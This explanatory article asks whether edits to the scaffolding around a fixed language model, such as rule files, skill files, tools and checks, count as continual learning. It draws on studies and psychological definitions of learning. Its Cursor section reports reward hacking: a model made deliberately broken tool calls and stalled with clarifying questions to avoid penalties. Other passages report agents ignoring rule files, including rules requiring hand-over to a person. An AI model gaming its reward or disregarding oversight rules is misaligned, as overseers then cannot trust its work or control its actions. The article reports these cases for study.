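# Whether improving the scaffolding around a fixed AI model counts as continual learning

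## The fixed model and the scaffolding around it

Continual learning is the ability to gain new knowledge or skills from ongoing experience while keeping the old ones. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, normally stops changing when its developer releases it. Engineers keep changing the products built on the model by rewriting its standing instructions, connecting new tools and saving notes from past work. After a few months, a product often does its job better even though the model inside is the same. Researchers disagree about whether that improvement is continual learning.

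### Weights, training and deployment

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

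Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training use other signals, such as people's ratings of whole answers, but they also work by changing the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction to the subject, equates learning with updating weights, which is one side of the disagreement.

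At deployment, the developer copies the finished weights onto servers, which only read them from then on. A user's praise or correction in a chat doesn't change the weights. It can still affect the rest of that chat, because the model works from its context, which is all the text and other input it can take into account at one time. If a user asks early on for metric units, the request stays in the context and later answers use them. This change in responses due to the context, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

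When the session ends, the context is lost. The next session starts with the same weights and a new context, so the first session has not changed the model. Some chat products seem to remember their users because, as Transformer explains, they store information from earlier chats in a separate database and consult it when needed. The article compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

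### The parts of the scaffolding

On its own a model turns text into more text. What makes it a coding assistant or a customer-service agent is the scaffolding, everything around the model that shapes its inputs and actions. Many papers call this the "harness". Its usual parts are these:

- The prompt is the text that opens the model's context: the user's request and, ahead of it, a system prompt in which the developer sets out the job and its limits.
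- A rule file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions for a project ("run the tests before saving a change"), and the software loads it at the start of each session.
- Skill files hold written procedures, sometimes with code, which the model can load when a task calls for them.
- Tools are programs that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for instance a web search or a command line.
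- Stored notes are records of earlier sessions, kept in files or a database, from which relevant passages go back into the context.
- Routing code is ordinary software that controls the order of events: which model receives a request, when to call it again, when to stop and ask a person.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides the scaffolding more coarsely, into memory, skills and protocols (the rules by which the system interacts and behaves). It also describes a shift towards systems writing their own scaffolding. Tool sets and rules of behaviour used to be fixed, but some systems now generate reusable skills, and some revise their rules after feedback.

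Every item on the list except the user's request outlasts the session, so an edit to any of them is a persistent update, a change that still affects behaviour in later sessions. A person can make such an edit in a text editor, read it over and undo it. Many companies that build on a language model rent access to it and never hold the weights, so the scaffolding is most of what they can change. Google, for example, also lets customers adapt its Gemini models through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of the original ones while the originals stay fixed.

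### The classical continual learning problem

Research on continual learning is decades older than these products, and it developed with a focus on weights. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as the skill of learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. "Non-stationary" means that the kind of data changes over time, and "incrementally" means that new knowledge should add to the old without overwriting it.

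In the standard formal version, which Hou and colleagues set out, tasks arrive in sequence, each with its own data and its own loss (a number that measures how badly the learner does on the task). At step *k* the learner trains on task *k*, with little or no access to the data from tasks 1 to *k* − 1. It must still try to keep the total expected loss over all *k* tasks low, though it can no longer measure most of the losses in that total.

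Neural networks are bad at learning a new task without forgetting an old one, and a network with two weights shows why. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Task A requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, and the weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B requires an output of 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training those weights on B alone changes only *w*₁, because the second input is zero, and ends at (3, 1). The network now solves task B but outputs 4 on task A instead of 2. The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, and training that alternated between A and B would have found them. Training on B alone didn't, because nothing in B's data penalizes errors on A.

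Researchers saw early that some such loss would occur, but at first they expected it to be mild. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small adjustments for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found instead that simple networks lost earlier material drastically after even a little training on something new. McCloskey and Cohen noted that people forget far less than this, and called the effect catastrophic. Catastrophic forgetting now means the sharp loss of an earlier ability when a system is updated for a new one.

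Most remedies for forgetting work on the weights or the training data. Replay mixes stored or artificially generated examples of old tasks into the new training. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or reserve separate parts of the network for separate tasks. All of them face a trade-off between stability, which is keeping what the network has learned, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn more. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that methods that reduce forgetting often make the network worse at learning, so they insist that preventing forgetting does not by itself solve the problem. A deployed model with fixed weights is the extreme case, because it neither loses old knowledge nor gains new knowledge between sessions.

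### Why developers seldom update weights from use

A popular model handles an enormous number of conversations, which look like free training material. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the absence of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem", and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Three obstacles explain most of their reluctance to keep training a model on its conversations.

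A model in use seldom gets a clear training signal. In ordinary training, its output can be checked against the actual next token or by a test that its code passes or fails. But a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up, and an approving click may reward flattery. Some users are also hostile. According to Transformer, if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would erode its original training with enough updates.

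Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can also damage a language model's other abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues report an experiment in which Luo and colleagues put language models through successive rounds of fine-tuning. Domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined, and among models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined more. Tests on a benchmark called TRACE showed that training on a sequence of new tasks also eroded instruction-following and safety behaviour, which would be worse to lose unnoticed.

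*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the weights a network uses to score each possible next token, specifically the weights for tokens that hardly occur in the new data. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others, so the score of a token missing from the new data is only ever pushed down. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which turns a faint, steady push into a full-sized step. In tests on models of up to 12 billion weights, a one-line change to the algorithm removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in the seven configurations where training stayed stable.

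Damage is not inevitable, either. Hou and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new bodies of text with almost no decline on the old, given a suitable training schedule and a small amount of the original data mixed in. But people who want to update a model often cannot get the text it was trained on, which is why *A Deafening Silence* looks for a remedy that does not need it.

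The remaining obstacle is cost. According to van de Ven and colleagues, firms that want a network to absorb new data tend to retrain it periodically from scratch on everything, old and new, despite the computing cost. Smaller updates need less computing, but Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out that they still require training infrastructure, risk forgetting, and need a new round of evaluation and safety checks every time. They judge the total prohibitive for many organisations. All three work for a company that makes an external memory system for AI agents, so they have an interest in weight updates looking expensive. But their point about evaluation is hard to dispute, because test results from before an update describe a different model.

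### Systems that do update weights from use

Some companies update weights from use anyway, and outside language models they do so at very large scale. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommendation model at Yandex Music, a streaming service. Software groups each listening event with the rest of its session over a 15-minute window and passes it to a training process, which sends fresh weights to the live service every 10 minutes. Half of all events reach the live model within 45 minutes, and 99 percent within an hour. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, for the model that selects live-stream advertisements for more than 400 million daily users. The system trains the model continually on their interactions and copies the new weights to the live servers at intervals. Continual training is easier for both models than for a chatbot, because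 their task is narrow and plays, skips and purchases indicate fairly well whether a recommendation worked.

Among language models, the best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The company's accounts of its training methods predate the sale.) Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how that response becomes a training signal. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing no suggestion scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which equals *p* − 0.25. Training for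 a higher score therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above one in four.

The method needs data produced by the current version of the model, so each update has to go out to users before the next one can begin. In September 2025 a full cycle took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Jain called the approach unusual and said most other providers used static datasets or paid labellers for training and released a new model every few months.

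Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, is closer to a general assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes an update cycle that takes about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for any decline, and releases it if the results are good. In its own comparison on live users, Cursor measured modest gains, with the model's edits staying in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13 percent.

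The same post shows how easily the reward signal goes wrong. At first the team discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the model began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. People noticed both problems and fixed the reward rules by hand.

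Even in these systems, the model stays fixed during use. A programmer who rejects a suggestion is still using the same weights a second later, and any effect of the rejection arrives hours later, combined with the effects of other users' feedback. Google's Titans design goes further by including a small memory module that changes its own weights as it runs, while the main model stays fixed. But for most language models in use, lasting improvement between releases comes from edits to the scaffolding.

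One view is that those edits count as continual learning because experience lastingly improves the behavior of the system as a whole, whichever part holds the change. Another is that they don't, because the learner is the model and nothing inside it has changed.

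## How an edit to the scaffolding changes behaviour

Most edits to the scaffolding start with a failure. The software around an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) keeps a trace, a full record of what the agent did. Chase (2026) says in *Continual learning for AI agents* that every method for improving an agent, including retraining its model, relies on traces. Chase heads LangChain, which sells software for collecting traces, but it is hard to see how anyone could repair an agent without such a record.

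### The edit loop

In an invented example, a company's program includes a folder of code files that a generator builds from a schema, a file that lists the program's data formats. The generator rebuilds the code files every time someone builds the program. An engineer gives a coding agent 40 tasks, and it fails 12. When a task calls for a new field in the customer record, the agent adds the field to the generated file. The next build overwrites that file, so the field disappears and the tests fail.

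The engineer reads the traces of the 12 failures. The test results only report a missing field, but in every trace the agent searched for the customer record, found it in the generated folder and edited it there. Nothing in its context indicated that a program had written the file. Reading hundreds of traces takes a long time, so LangChain has AI agents read them in parallel and suggest changes. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes human review of those suggestions as helpful but optional.

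Next the engineer decides where to put the fix. *Agent Harness Engineering*, a software engineer's essay, matches some typical failures with fixes. If the agent didn't know about a convention, the engineer adds it to AGENTS.md. If it ran a destructive command, the engineer adds code that blocks the command, and if it got lost in a 40-step task, the engineer splits the work between a planning agent and an executing agent. The engineer also has to consider context use, because a line in a rule file takes up context in every session, whether or not it is relevant. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, a guide to the company's own coding agent, describes rules that load only when the agent reads files in a particular folder. A rule about generated files could work that way.

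The engineer then commits the edit, saving it to the project's shared history, from which colleagues' copies of the agent will also load it. The next session uses the new version. Rerunning the 40 tasks shows whether the edit worked and may show whether it broke something that used to work.

### A fixed model with a changing input

Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, supply a notation for this. They write F for the model, θ for its weights and H_n for the scaffolding in its *n*th version. If *u* is the user's request, then in simplified form the agent's response is

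F_θ(H_n(u))

The scaffolding turns the request into a context by adding the system prompt, the rule file and any relevant notes, and the model computes a response from that context. An edit replaces H_1 with H_2, so the response changes from F_θ(H_1(u)) to F_θ(H_2(u)), while F and θ stay the same.

With fixed weights, a given context always leads to the same probabilities for what comes next. Suppose the agent edits a generated file by hand in 30 percent of tasks without a rule against it in the context, and in 10 percent with the rule. Both rates follow from the same weights, so the model would have responded to the rule in the same way before the engineer thought of it. If someone deletes the rule, the rate goes back to 30 percent.

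The formula leaves out what the scaffolding does with the model's output. An agent calls its model many times during a task. After each call, the scaffolding reads the output, carries out the action it contains (such as saving a file or running a command) and adds the result to the context for the next call. An edit that changes the model's input can shift the probabilities of its actions, sometimes by a lot, while an edit to how the scaffolding handles the output can stop an action from being carried out, however probable it was.

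Kang and colleagues also formalise the commit. A proposed H_(n+1) replaces H_n only if it passes a test; otherwise H_n stays. In their system the model proposes the edits and software tests them, whereas in the loop above the engineer does both.

### Advisory and enforced edits

An advisory edit adds text that the model may ignore, while an enforced edit adds code, a test or a permission that blocks the error whatever the model produces. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Code documentation. It says that a CLAUDE.md file is context rather than enforced configuration, so the file's wording affects how reliably the agent follows it. Hooks are commands that the software runs at fixed points in its operation, and Anthropic recommends them for actions that must happen every time.

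In the example, the engineer starts with an advisory edit, a line in AGENTS.md: "Do not edit files in the generated folder. Change the schema and run the generator." On a second run of the 40 tasks, the agent obeys the line in eight of the 12 cases that went wrong before. Five of those eight now succeed. In the other three, the agent runs the generator with the wrong options and produces faulty files. Seven tasks still fail, counting these three and the four in which the agent disobeys the line.

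The second edit is a tool, a single command that runs the generator with the right options. It fixes the three tasks in which the agent was already trying to run the generator. It doesn't help with the four in which the agent still edits the generated file, because the agent never calls it there. A tool's code works the same way every time, but the model still chooses whether to call it.

The third edit is an automatic check that runs whenever the agent tries to save a file. If the file is in the generated folder, the check blocks the save and returns a message that names the schema and the new tool. The agent makes the same four attempts as before, and the check blocks all four. In three cases the agent reads the message and changes the schema correctly. In the fourth it gets the schema wrong, so one task still fails.

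| Scaffolding | Tasks with an attempted hand edit | Tasks with a saved hand edit | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| With the rule | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| With the rule and the tool | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| With the rule, the tool and the check | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Only the rule reduced how often the model tried to edit generated files. The check blocked only the attempts it could detect. If it watches just the agent's file-saving tool, the agent can still change a generated file through the command line. The engineer could close that gap with a test that reruns the generator and rejects any change whose generated files don't match the result. None of the three changed the weights, so in a project without these edits the same agent would go back to editing generated files by hand.

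### How often agents follow written rules

The invented agent ignored its rule in four cases out of 12. Rates for real agents vary widely. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) mention "do not edit generated files" as a typical rule, but they tested one that a program could check easily, which required the agent to put a certain comment in every Python function it added or changed. They appended this rule to the rule files of 86 programming tasks in four wordings and ran each combination of task and wording three times. A session counted as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment.

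Claude Opus 5 complied in 64 to 78 percent of sessions, depending on the wording. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 72 percent when the rule was a plain instruction and in 17 percent when it was a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without the comment..."). The weights and the rest of the rule file were the same in both conditions, so rephrasing one sentence of the scaffolding was enough to change compliance by 54 percentage points. Two open-weight models stayed below 21 percent with every wording, but they ran in different scaffolding from the Claude models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the scaffolding. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence for each style, and the prohibition was awkwardly worded, so a simple "do not edit" might get higher compliance.

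Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects instead. They collected 621 versions of rule files from 268 code repositories, along with 6,541 sets of changes that agents made while those versions were in force. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote small programs to check whether agents followed them. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check against at least one relevant change, agents always followed 54.4 percent, never followed 37.3 percent, and followed the rest some of the time.

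Individual figures in that study are rough. The median instruction had only three relevant changes to check, and when one of the researchers reviewed 94 of the checking programs by hand, only 71 percent tested the instruction correctly. However, the split between "always" and "never" remained when the team kept only instructions with at least five relevant changes. The study also has no comparison group of agents working without the rules, so some of the instructions that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

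A rule also has to be in the agent's context to have an effect. Many open-source projects keep their policy on AI-written contributions in a separate file, which the software doesn't load automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that the four agents tested opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. Loading the text doesn't guarantee compliance either. None of the agents complied with rules that required them to hand the work over to a person, even under the conditions designed to help. They complied more often with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. An enforced edit is therefore a safer choice when an engineer needs an agent to stop.

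### Whether rule files help agents finish their tasks

Following a rule is different from completing a task, and the best-known experiment on rule files found a large difference between the two. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks drawn from real changes to 12 Python projects whose developers had committed rule files. The agents worked on each task once with the developers' file, once with a file written by a language model, and once with no file. The team also ran 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark of bugs in popular projects. Those projects had no rule files, so the team compared only a model-written file with none. Tests determined whether each task had succeeded.

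The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, which could be chance (p = 0.21). The model-written files lowered it by 2 percent on the new tasks and by 0.5 percent on SWE-bench Lite, which could also be chance. But the developers' files outperformed the model-written ones by a statistically significant margin. Costs clearly rose, by 20 to 23 percent with the model-written files and by up to 19 percent with the developers' files.

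The files did affect what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Many of the files included an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only special requirements and leave out anything an agent could learn from the project itself.

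The developers had written their rule files as general guidance. Nobody had looked at the agents' failures on these tasks and written a rule against the cause, so this result isn't evidence that edits to rule files don't work. In the invented example, the rule helped because it supplied the one fact that the agent lacked in 12 tasks. The success measure also misses part of what rule files are for. A project may use AGENTS.md to teach agents its code style, but a test of whether the code runs doesn't measure whether they learned it.

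*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study of 288 runs with two agents, looked more closely at why the files had so little effect on success. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of runs without a rule file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 58.8 percent without and 56.9 percent with. In the runs that narrowly failed, the agents had typically misjudged the design or made a subtle programming error that no fact in the rule file would have prevented. By Khatri's calculation, the experiment had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so it proves little by itself.

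One line in a rule file changed how an agent worked. The file, written for a compiler called opshin, included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per run, compared with 3.67 without it. It also finished about a quarter sooner, but was no more likely to succeed. Khatri noticed the effect only when looking through the results afterwards, and the evidence comes from a handful of tasks, so it is a plausible illustration more than a finding.

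### Two companies' accounts of the loop

The main accounts of people diagnosing and repairing failures over months come from companies describing their own products. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal software product with Codex. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and allowed nobody to write code by hand. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes.

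When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what capability was missing and had Codex itself add the tool, document or check. They almost never told it to try harder. At first they put all their guidance into one large AGENTS.md. The file took up context needed for the task, went out of date quickly and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and wrote programs that check whether those documents are current.

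Where documents weren't enough, the team turned the rule into code. Lopopolo describes custom linters (programs that scan code for forbidden patterns) and tests that reject any change that breaks the planned structure. The linters' error messages add instructions for fixing the fault to the agent's context. Like the check in the invented example, such an edit blocks the mistake and also guides the agent's next step. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they wrote their standards as mechanical rules and set agents to search for violations in the background.

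Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, but there was no second team to compare it with. The account also gives no success rates before and after any edit. Lopopolo names GPT-5 as the model behind the first commit but doesn't say whether the team kept the same model for all five months, so some of the improvement may have come from newer weights. The account is good evidence of how the loop works in a large project, but weak evidence of how much the edits achieved.

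Trivedy describes work on LangChain's coding agent, which was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The model was GPT-5.2-Codex throughout. The agent scored 52.8 percent with LangChain's default scaffolding and 66.5 percent after several rounds of edits to the scaffolding, a gain of about 12 tasks.

In the traces, the most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread it, decided it looked right and stopped without testing it. The team changed the system prompt to require a plan, a test and a comparison with the original request. It also added code that interrupts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work. Other additions gave the agent a map of its folders at the start, warned it when time was running out, and suggested a new approach after it had edited the same file many times. These additions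 use code to deliver advice, so the agent always gets the reminder but may not follow it. Trivedy notes that it sometimes carries on with a failing approach anyway.

Two features of the experiment make the 13.7-point gain hard to interpret. First, the team adjusted how much reasoning the model did before acting. The agent kept running out of time with maximum reasoning at every step and scored 53.9 percent. It scored 63.6 percent with a slightly lower setting, and a mixture of the two produced the final 66.5. Trivedy doesn't give the setting behind the original 52.8, so some of the gain may come from a better setting rather than the prompts and code. Second, the team developed its edits by studying failures on the same benchmark used for the final score. Warnings about time, for example, suit a test with strict time limits and might do little in ordinary work. The result shows that scaffolding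 can substantially change a fixed model's score, but how much of the gain would carry over to new tasks is unknown.

### Skill files and stored tools

Skill files have produced larger gains than general rule files in controlled tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and scaffolding on 87 tasks, with and without skill files that people had prepared. The files contained methods for a whole class of problems and no answers to the specific tasks. The average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and all 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. (When agents wrote the skill files themselves, in three of the combinations, they did worse than with none.)

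The gains were largest in fields the models probably knew least about. Success rates rose from 42.0 to 70.8 percent in natural science and from 37.6 to 49.2 percent in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that training data covers software work better than specialised scientific procedures. That would also help explain why Gloaguen and colleagues found little benefit from rule files on Python projects, where a capable model already knows most of what a general guide contains.

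The 16.6-point average probably overstates what a typical skill file would do. While building the benchmark, the SkillsBench team discarded tasks on which the test conditions made no measurable difference, and it gave each agent only files that suited the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the benchmark's tasks and made it harder for the agent to choose the right files. Performance was best when researchers told the agent which files to load. It fell substantially when the agent had to decide whether to load them, and fell again when they were mixed with irrelevant files from a collection of 34,000. A skill file therefore helps only if the scaffolding or the model finds it when it is needed.

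Earlier research on tool libraries had shown that a system may not reuse something useful it has stored. The model in these systems wrote small tools while solving problems and saved them for later. LEGO-Prover wrote mathematical proofs for a proof-checking program and stored lemmas, intermediate results that later proofs could build on. TroVE wrote Python functions to answer mathematics questions. Both scored better than earlier methods, and their papers attributed the improvement to the growing libraries.

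*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether the libraries were responsible for the gains. LEGO-Prover had stored more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the model's input for the final successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE's final libraries held 15 functions, and across 3,201 test questions the system reused a function in a correct answer three times. With reuse disabled, LEGO-Prover solved one problem fewer in a small trial, and TroVE did better on three of the four subjects tested. The paper attributes the gains mainly to retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote among several answers, which take extra computing but don't need a library.

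*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), by the same group, repeated the analysis of LEGO-Prover with newer models. This time no stored lemma appeared word for word in two successful proofs. Each LEGO-Prover attempt also used roughly six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler method without a library, and 14 times as much with one model. When both methods had the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that a system benefits from its stored experience. Researchers also have to check whether the system used what it stored, and how well it would have done with the same computing but without the stored experience.

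Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the mathematics questions might be too varied for reuse to help. Later work supports that explanation. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) built 126 tasks designed to repeat the same steps, such as analysing the history of five code repositories in a row. Agents could save a working sequence of tool calls as a small program and run it again. With this option GPT-5.2 completed 114 tasks instead of 109, and it used 79 percent fewer tokens on the tasks it solved both ways. The option therefore mainly saved tokens, and because the repetition was often within a single task, not all of the reuse carried over from one task to the next. Stored tools are useful when the same situation comes up again. A rule about generated files meets that condition as long as the project keeps its generator, since any later task that changes a data format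 can run into the same problem.

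## Functional and mechanistic definitions of learning

Psychologists disagreed about what counts as learning long before language models existed. The review article *Learning* (Lövdén, Hansson and Voits, 2026) reports that one earlier survey listed more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science, and that several handbooks on learning leave the term undefined.

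Many of these definitions are either functional or mechanistic. Under a functional definition, learning is a change in behaviour caused by experience, whatever the means. A mechanistic definition requires experience to alter something inside the learner that then governs its behaviour. In the generated-files example, the agent's behaviour changed but its weights did not, so the two kinds of definition can give different answers about whether it learned.

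### The three conditions of the functional definition

In 2013 the psychologists Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors contrasted the two kinds and proposed a functional definition of their own. They define learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. This definition has three conditions:

- **A change in behaviour.** Behaviour includes any observable response to the environment, from pressing a lever to salivating or electrical activity in the brain. It excludes anything outside the organism.
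- **A regularity in the environment.** This means any pattern that goes beyond one stimulus at one moment, such as a noise that keeps recurring or a lever press that brings food. The condition rules out a startled jump at a single loud bang.
- **A causal link.** The regularity must be the reason why the behaviour changed. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex disappears with age. If it disappears because of repeated touching, the baby has learned. If the brain simply matures on a fixed schedule, the baby has not.

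Nobody can observe the causal link directly. Johansson (2024), who applies this tradition to an AI program in *Machine Psychology*, explains that an observer has to infer it from how behaviour changes when the environment changes. The definition also doesn't require improvement, so a person who comes to fear a harmless animal after a few bad encounters has learned something.

The agent's 12 failures were a regularity, because each time it edited a generated file by hand, the next build erased the edit. Psychologists call learning from the consequences of one's own actions operant conditioning. In Johansson's example, a rat receives water for pressing a lever when classical music plays, and starts pressing it whenever it hears that music. The coding agent's actions also had consequences, but it would have kept making the mistake if the engineer had not stepped in.

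### Latent learning and inner change

In 1930 Tolman and Honzik reported experiments in which rats explored a maze that contained no food. The exploration had no visible effect on the rats' behaviour at the time, but they learned the location of food more easily once it was added. They had apparently learned something earlier without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning. Lövdén and colleagues call the general problem "behavioral silence" and consider it a serious one for functional definitions. They view learning as an internal process and a change in behaviour as evidence of it.

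Under a mechanistic definition, the rats in the maze clearly learned, because exploring changed something inside them and the change lasted until food gave them a reason to use it. The definition can also separate learning from other effects of experience. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who sprains an ankle and then walks more slowly. Experience has changed the person's behaviour, but not through the mechanisms that support learning.

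De Houwer and colleagues reply that a cause can come long before its effect. The exploration can explain what the rats did later even if nobody knows how they stored what they found. The drawback is that an observer can't say a rat has learned until its behaviour has changed.

They also argue that mechanistic definitions are hard to apply, because researchers don't know exactly what changes inside an animal or how to detect it. Researchers therefore infer the inner change from behaviour, which can mislead them. Many psychologists once equated classical conditioning (a dog salivating at a light that has regularly come before food) with the unconscious formation of links between stimuli and responses. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s then found little evidence of conditioning in people who were unaware that the events were connected. An influential review in 1974 concluded that there was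 no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans, and many psychologists lost interest in the subject. But the experiments had discredited only one explanation of conditioning, and people do show the effect.

This argument is weaker for language models, because an engineer can compare two copies of a model's weights and confirm that they are identical, which nobody can do with a rat's brain. Working out what a change in the weights means is much harder, but in the generated-files example the weights did not change. Under a definition that requires such a change, the agent did not learn.

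Scaffolding can also store something that has no visible effect. The rule about generated files does nothing until a task calls for changing one, and most of LEGO-Prover's stored lemmas never appeared in the input for a successful proof. Under a functional definition, a lemma that never affects the system's behaviour doesn't count as learning. Under a mechanistic definition that treats the library as part of the learner, every saved lemma could count. The functional definition is more useful here because users care whether the system got better at proofs.

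### Machines, groups and the choice of system

The 2013 definition applies only to organisms. *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?* (Burgos, 2018) points out that most behavioural definitions don't depend on a nervous system but tend to exclude machines because they mention only living things. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2022) removes that restriction. It defines learning as a change in how a system responds to a stimulus as a result of regularities in the system's environment. The system can be an animal, a gene, a robot or a group.

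De Houwer calls this definition "mechanism-free" in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*. Different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition based on storage makes them hard to compare. He is willing to describe evolution as learning by a species.

Johansson explains that De Houwer and Hughes make this extension by replacing "response" with "state transition", a change from one state to another, such as from exploring a cage to pressing a lever. A behaviour is a state transition in relation to a stimulus. A system is a set of states that an observer picks out to describe change, so the observer partly decides where the system ends. An observer could treat a robot as one system or as several interdependent systems, such as its arm, sensors and software.

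De Houwer uses a school of fish to show why that decision matters. A fish at the front repeatedly finds sharks near a shipwreck and learns to avoid the wreck. The fish at the back avoid it too, but only because they follow the fish ahead. The school has learned to avoid the wreck, although many of its members have learned nothing about it.

Whether the coding agent has learned likewise depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, its environment is the context it receives, and the new rule is a new stimulus in that environment. The model still responds to any given context exactly as it did before, so it has not learned. The 2013 definition gives the same result because it excludes things outside the organism, and a rule file is outside the model.

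If the system is the model with its scaffolding, the stimulus is the user's request, and the rule file is part of what responds to it. A request for a new field in the customer record used to lead to a hand edit and now leads to a schema change. The 12 failures explain the difference, so all three conditions appear to hold. Under this definition of the system, even the automatic check contributes to learning, though the model attempted as many hand edits after the engineer added it as before.

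However, De Houwer and Hughes also say that their definition distinguishes learning from programming a system, and typing a rule into a file looks a lot like programming. One way to separate the two is by their causes. A programmer can change a system for reasons unrelated to anything that has happened to it, but this engineer changed the system because it had failed. If the engineer counts as part of the system, the case is more like the school of fish, where one member discovers the danger and the others follow.

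### Simon's definition and the durability argument

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, defined learning in *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983) as changes that enable a system to do the same task, or others of the same kind, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time" (quoted in Doyle (1988), *On Rationality and Learning*). The edits to the agent's scaffolding easily meet this definition, because they cut its failures from 12 to one. Unlike De Houwer's definition, Simon's requires improvement, but it doesn't mention experience or place any other condition on what caused the change.

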